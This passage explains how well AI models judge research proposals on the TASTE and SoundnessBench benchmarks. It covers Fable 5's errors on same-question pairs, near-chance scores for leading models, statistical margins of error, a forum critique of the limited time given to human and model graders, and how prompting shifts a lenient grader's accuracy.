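Much of Fable 5's shortfall came from the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions, it was right 69% of the time, which is too close to the human estimate to show a difference with so few pairs. Given that result, its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points. A grader can therefore score below chance by consistently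 applying the wrong standard.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General ability may therefore not carry over to judging proposals, but the scores are imprecise. If two models' errors are unrelated, the difference between scores of 60% and 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Even the lowest score, about 41%, could be luck, because a low score is distinguishable from guessing only if it is under about 40%. Baig and colleagues likewise caution that so few pairs make it hard to compare models. Researchers would need nearly 1,500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% between two models with unrelated errors.

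A commenter on the web forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The people had about ten minutes per proposal, since they spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each batch of 15. The commenter noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort on both sides might raise the scores, but it might also change the labels. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal and 9% because someone did not know of relevant earlier work.

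A grader that marks proposals one at a time can also fail by accepting almost everything. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which compares models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' verdicts, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 74.4% of the sound ones and 55.6% of the weak ones. This raised the average of the two rates from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 65%, with no change in the model's size.
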